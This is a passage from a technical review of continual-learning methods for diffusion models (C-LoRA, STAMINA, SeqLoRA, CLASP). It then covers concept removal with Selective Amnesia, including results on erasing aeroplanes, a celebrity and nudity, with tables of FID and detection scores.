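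Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Diffusion*, introduced C-LoRA for this problem. It adapts Stable Diffusion's cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the image, and changes only the matrices that process the text. Each concept gets a new word and a new pair A and B, which C-LoRA adds to all the earlier ones. While learning concept t, it also minimises

|| |sum of earlier A B| ⊙ A_t B_t ||²

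where ⊙ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. Changing an entry is costly if earlier concepts changed it a lot. Unlike EWC, this penalty makes no use of likelihood, so it has no built-in preference for fine detail. It also ignores how an entry affects the images, so changing a previously untouched entry costs nothing even if it alters an old face.

Smith and colleagues use CLIP features to measure two differences between sets of images. The final distance compares generated images with real ones after the model has learned the last concept. The drift compares images of a concept generated just after the model learned it with images of the same concept generated at the end of the sequence. Unlike the usual forgetting score, this measure counts an improvement as drift too.

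*Continual Diffusion with STAMINA* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) uses the same measures on longer sequences. The table gives the final distance, then the drift, both multiplied by 1,000. Custom Diffusion finetunes the text matrices directly, while Textual Inversion learns only the new words.

| | 10 faces | 10 waterfalls | 50 faces and waterfalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual Inversion | 2.98, 0.00 | 3.84, 0.00 | 2.52, 0.00 (improved version) |
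| Custom Diffusion | 7.72, 7.08 | 5.04, 4.19 | 5.99, 5.67 |
| Custom Diffusion with EWC | 4.64, 2.95 | 4.61, 3.25 | 5.15, 3.95 |
| Custom Diffusion with generative replay | 17.34, 11.91 | 14.83, 10.54 | – |
| C-LoRA | 2.04, 0.32 | 2.82, 0.30 | 3.09, 1.41 |
| STAMINA | – | – | 2.29, 0.01 |

On ten concepts, C-LoRA had the best final distance and very little drift. EWC helped less, because a strong penalty stopped the model from learning new faces and a weak one let it forget the old ones. Generative replay collapsed as artefacts built up in the replayed images. Textual Inversion had no drift because it never changes the model, but its likenesses were worse than C-LoRA's.

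After 50 concepts, C-LoRA does worse than the improved Textual Inversion. As more entries change, its penalty covers more of each matrix and leaves less room for new concepts. The weights' distance from their pretrained values grew quickly during the first few tasks and then levelled off. STAMINA therefore learns a mask of zeros and ones that limits each update to selected entries. An extra loss term increases the number of zeros in the mask. STAMINA also uses a small network to produce each concept's new word.

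STAMINA's final distance of 2.29 is close to the 2.16 that Smith and colleagues give as an upper bound on performance. The masks may not be the main reason, though. Removing them raised the distance to 2.91, while replacing the word-producing network with ordinary learned words raised it to 3.89. Longer training made the second increase somewhat smaller.

C-LoRA's stored adapters can also be used to undo forgetting. Dropping every adapter added after concept t restores the exact weights the model had when it finished learning t. The restored model can't draw later concepts, so this helps with requests for old concepts alone but not with pictures that combine old and new ones.

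*SeqLoRA* (Parsa, Simsar and colleagues, 2026) reduces interference between adapters by keeping their input directions perpendicular. An adapter that adds A_j B_jᵀ to a weight matrix adds A_j B_jᵀ x to the output for every input x, including inputs that belong to other concepts. This unwanted term vanishes only if x is perpendicular to the columns of B_j. SeqLoRA makes each new B perpendicular to all earlier ones and trains both A and B, whereas some earlier methods set B randomly and did not train it.

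Even when adapters are perpendicular, an input meant for one can overlap with another's directions, so some interference remains. The input's dimension also limits how many perpendicular adapters can fit. A 768-dimensional input has room for 48 adapters of rank 16, or 192 of rank 4. Parsa and colleagues tested up to 101 concepts on Stable Diffusion and found that SeqLoRA preserved identities better than methods that merge separately trained adapters.

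*CLASP* (Gromski, Krukowski and colleagues, 2026) avoids storing the adapters by training one network of fixed size to generate an adapter from a code for each concept. New training could change the adapters generated for old codes, so the method penalises the mean squared change in those adapters. This penalty applies to the network's outputs rather than its parameters, which makes it closer to distillation than to EWC. The user must specify which learned concept to draw.

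Over ten concepts, likeness measured with DINO features fell by 0.006 with CLASP, 0.023 with an earlier adapter method called CIDM, and 0.136 with sequential finetuning. After 50 concepts, likeness on the first ten had fallen by 0.060 with CLASP and 0.165 with Learning without Forgetting, an older distillation method. On the larger SDXL model, however, CLASP's image alignment score was 2.6 points below CIDM's published score.

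*Forget Less by Learning Together through Concept Consolidation* (Kaushik, Devulapally and colleagues, 2026) reports average CLIP image scores of 73.7 for finetuning, 75.9 for EWC, 76.9 for C-LoRA and 78.0 for CIDM. The paper's own method scores 79.8, but it trains on each concept separately and then uses what it learned from all of them together, so this isn't a like-for-like test of sequential learning. The scores also span a narrow range, so they should be read as cautiously as the CLIP scores in CLoG.

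### Removing a concept on purpose

The same tools can make a model forget a concept its owner chooses. *Selective Amnesia* (Heng and Soh, 2023) reverses EWC's Bayesian derivation to seek parameters that reflect only the data worth keeping. Finding them would mean lowering the likelihood of the unwanted concept while a diagonal EWC penalty kept the parameters near their original values.

That approach failed for two reasons. Without replay, the model gradually lost the concepts it was supposed to keep. Also, for diffusion models and variational autoencoders, training can lower only the variational bound, and lowering the bound need not lower the likelihood. When Heng and Soh tried the approach with replay on an autoencoder trained on MNIST, the model still drew zeros and its other digits became much worse.

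Their solution is to train the unwanted label or prompt towards a substitute, such as random pixels or pictures of an ordinary person. The full objective to maximise is

bound on substitute images − EWC penalty + bound on replayed images of everything else

The method doesn't need the original training data, because the original model generates both the replayed images and the images used to estimate the Fisher matrix. Heng and Soh prove that if the original model was perfect and the new one fits the substitute perfectly, the average log-likelihood of the unwanted images falls by the KL divergence from their distribution to the substitute's. A fall in likelihood would not by itself stop a model from generating something, as equal-weight replay showed on MNIST, but the substitute also gives the model something else to generate.

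They tested this by removing aeroplanes from diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10 and substituting random pixels. They used a classifier to check whether images requested as aeroplanes still looked like aeroplanes, and FID to measure image quality in the other nine classes.

| CIFAR-10 model | FID on other classes | Average probability of "aeroplane" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.67 | 0.979 |
| Replay and EWC, λ = 1 | 19.3 | 0.700 |
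| Replay and EWC, λ = 10 | 9.08 | 0.156 |
| Replay and EWC, λ = 100 | 8.33 | 0.235 |
| EWC without replay, λ = 10 | 126 | 0.737 |

Replay matters most here, as in the experiments of Wang, Gupta and colleagues. The diagonal penalty also helps, since raising λ from 1 to 10 halves the FID. This supports the suspicion that a tuned diagonal penalty can complement replay. The FID is good but does not reflect a slight loss of variety, with recall falling from 0.788 to 0.767. The classifier's probabilities are only a rough guide when the image is noise.

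Heng and Soh used Selective Amnesia to replace Brad Pitt with "a middle aged man" in Stable Diffusion. In images where a celebrity detector found a face, the average probability it assigned to Pitt fell from 0.606 to 0.075. Another method, ESD, reached 0.020, but 35% of its images had no detectable face, compared with 6% for Selective Amnesia. Images of other celebrities with similar features also changed slightly.

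Nudity was harder to remove because many prompts lead to it without naming it. On 4,703 test prompts, detections of exposed body parts fell from 809 to 292 with Selective Amnesia and to 133 with ESD. Most remaining cases came from prompts mentioning artists' styles or figures associated with nudity, so replacing the output for a few explicit words did not stop other prompts from producing it.

Heng and Soh don't report the likelihood of the removed images, but the choice of substitute should affect it strongly. A model that fitted uniformly random pixels perfectly would score 8 BPD on aeroplanes, so the forgetting would be obvious. With a realistic substitute, the low-noise steps could still denoise pictures of the removed person well. An auditor should therefore start the sampler from a partly noised photograph as well as from a prompt and pure noise.
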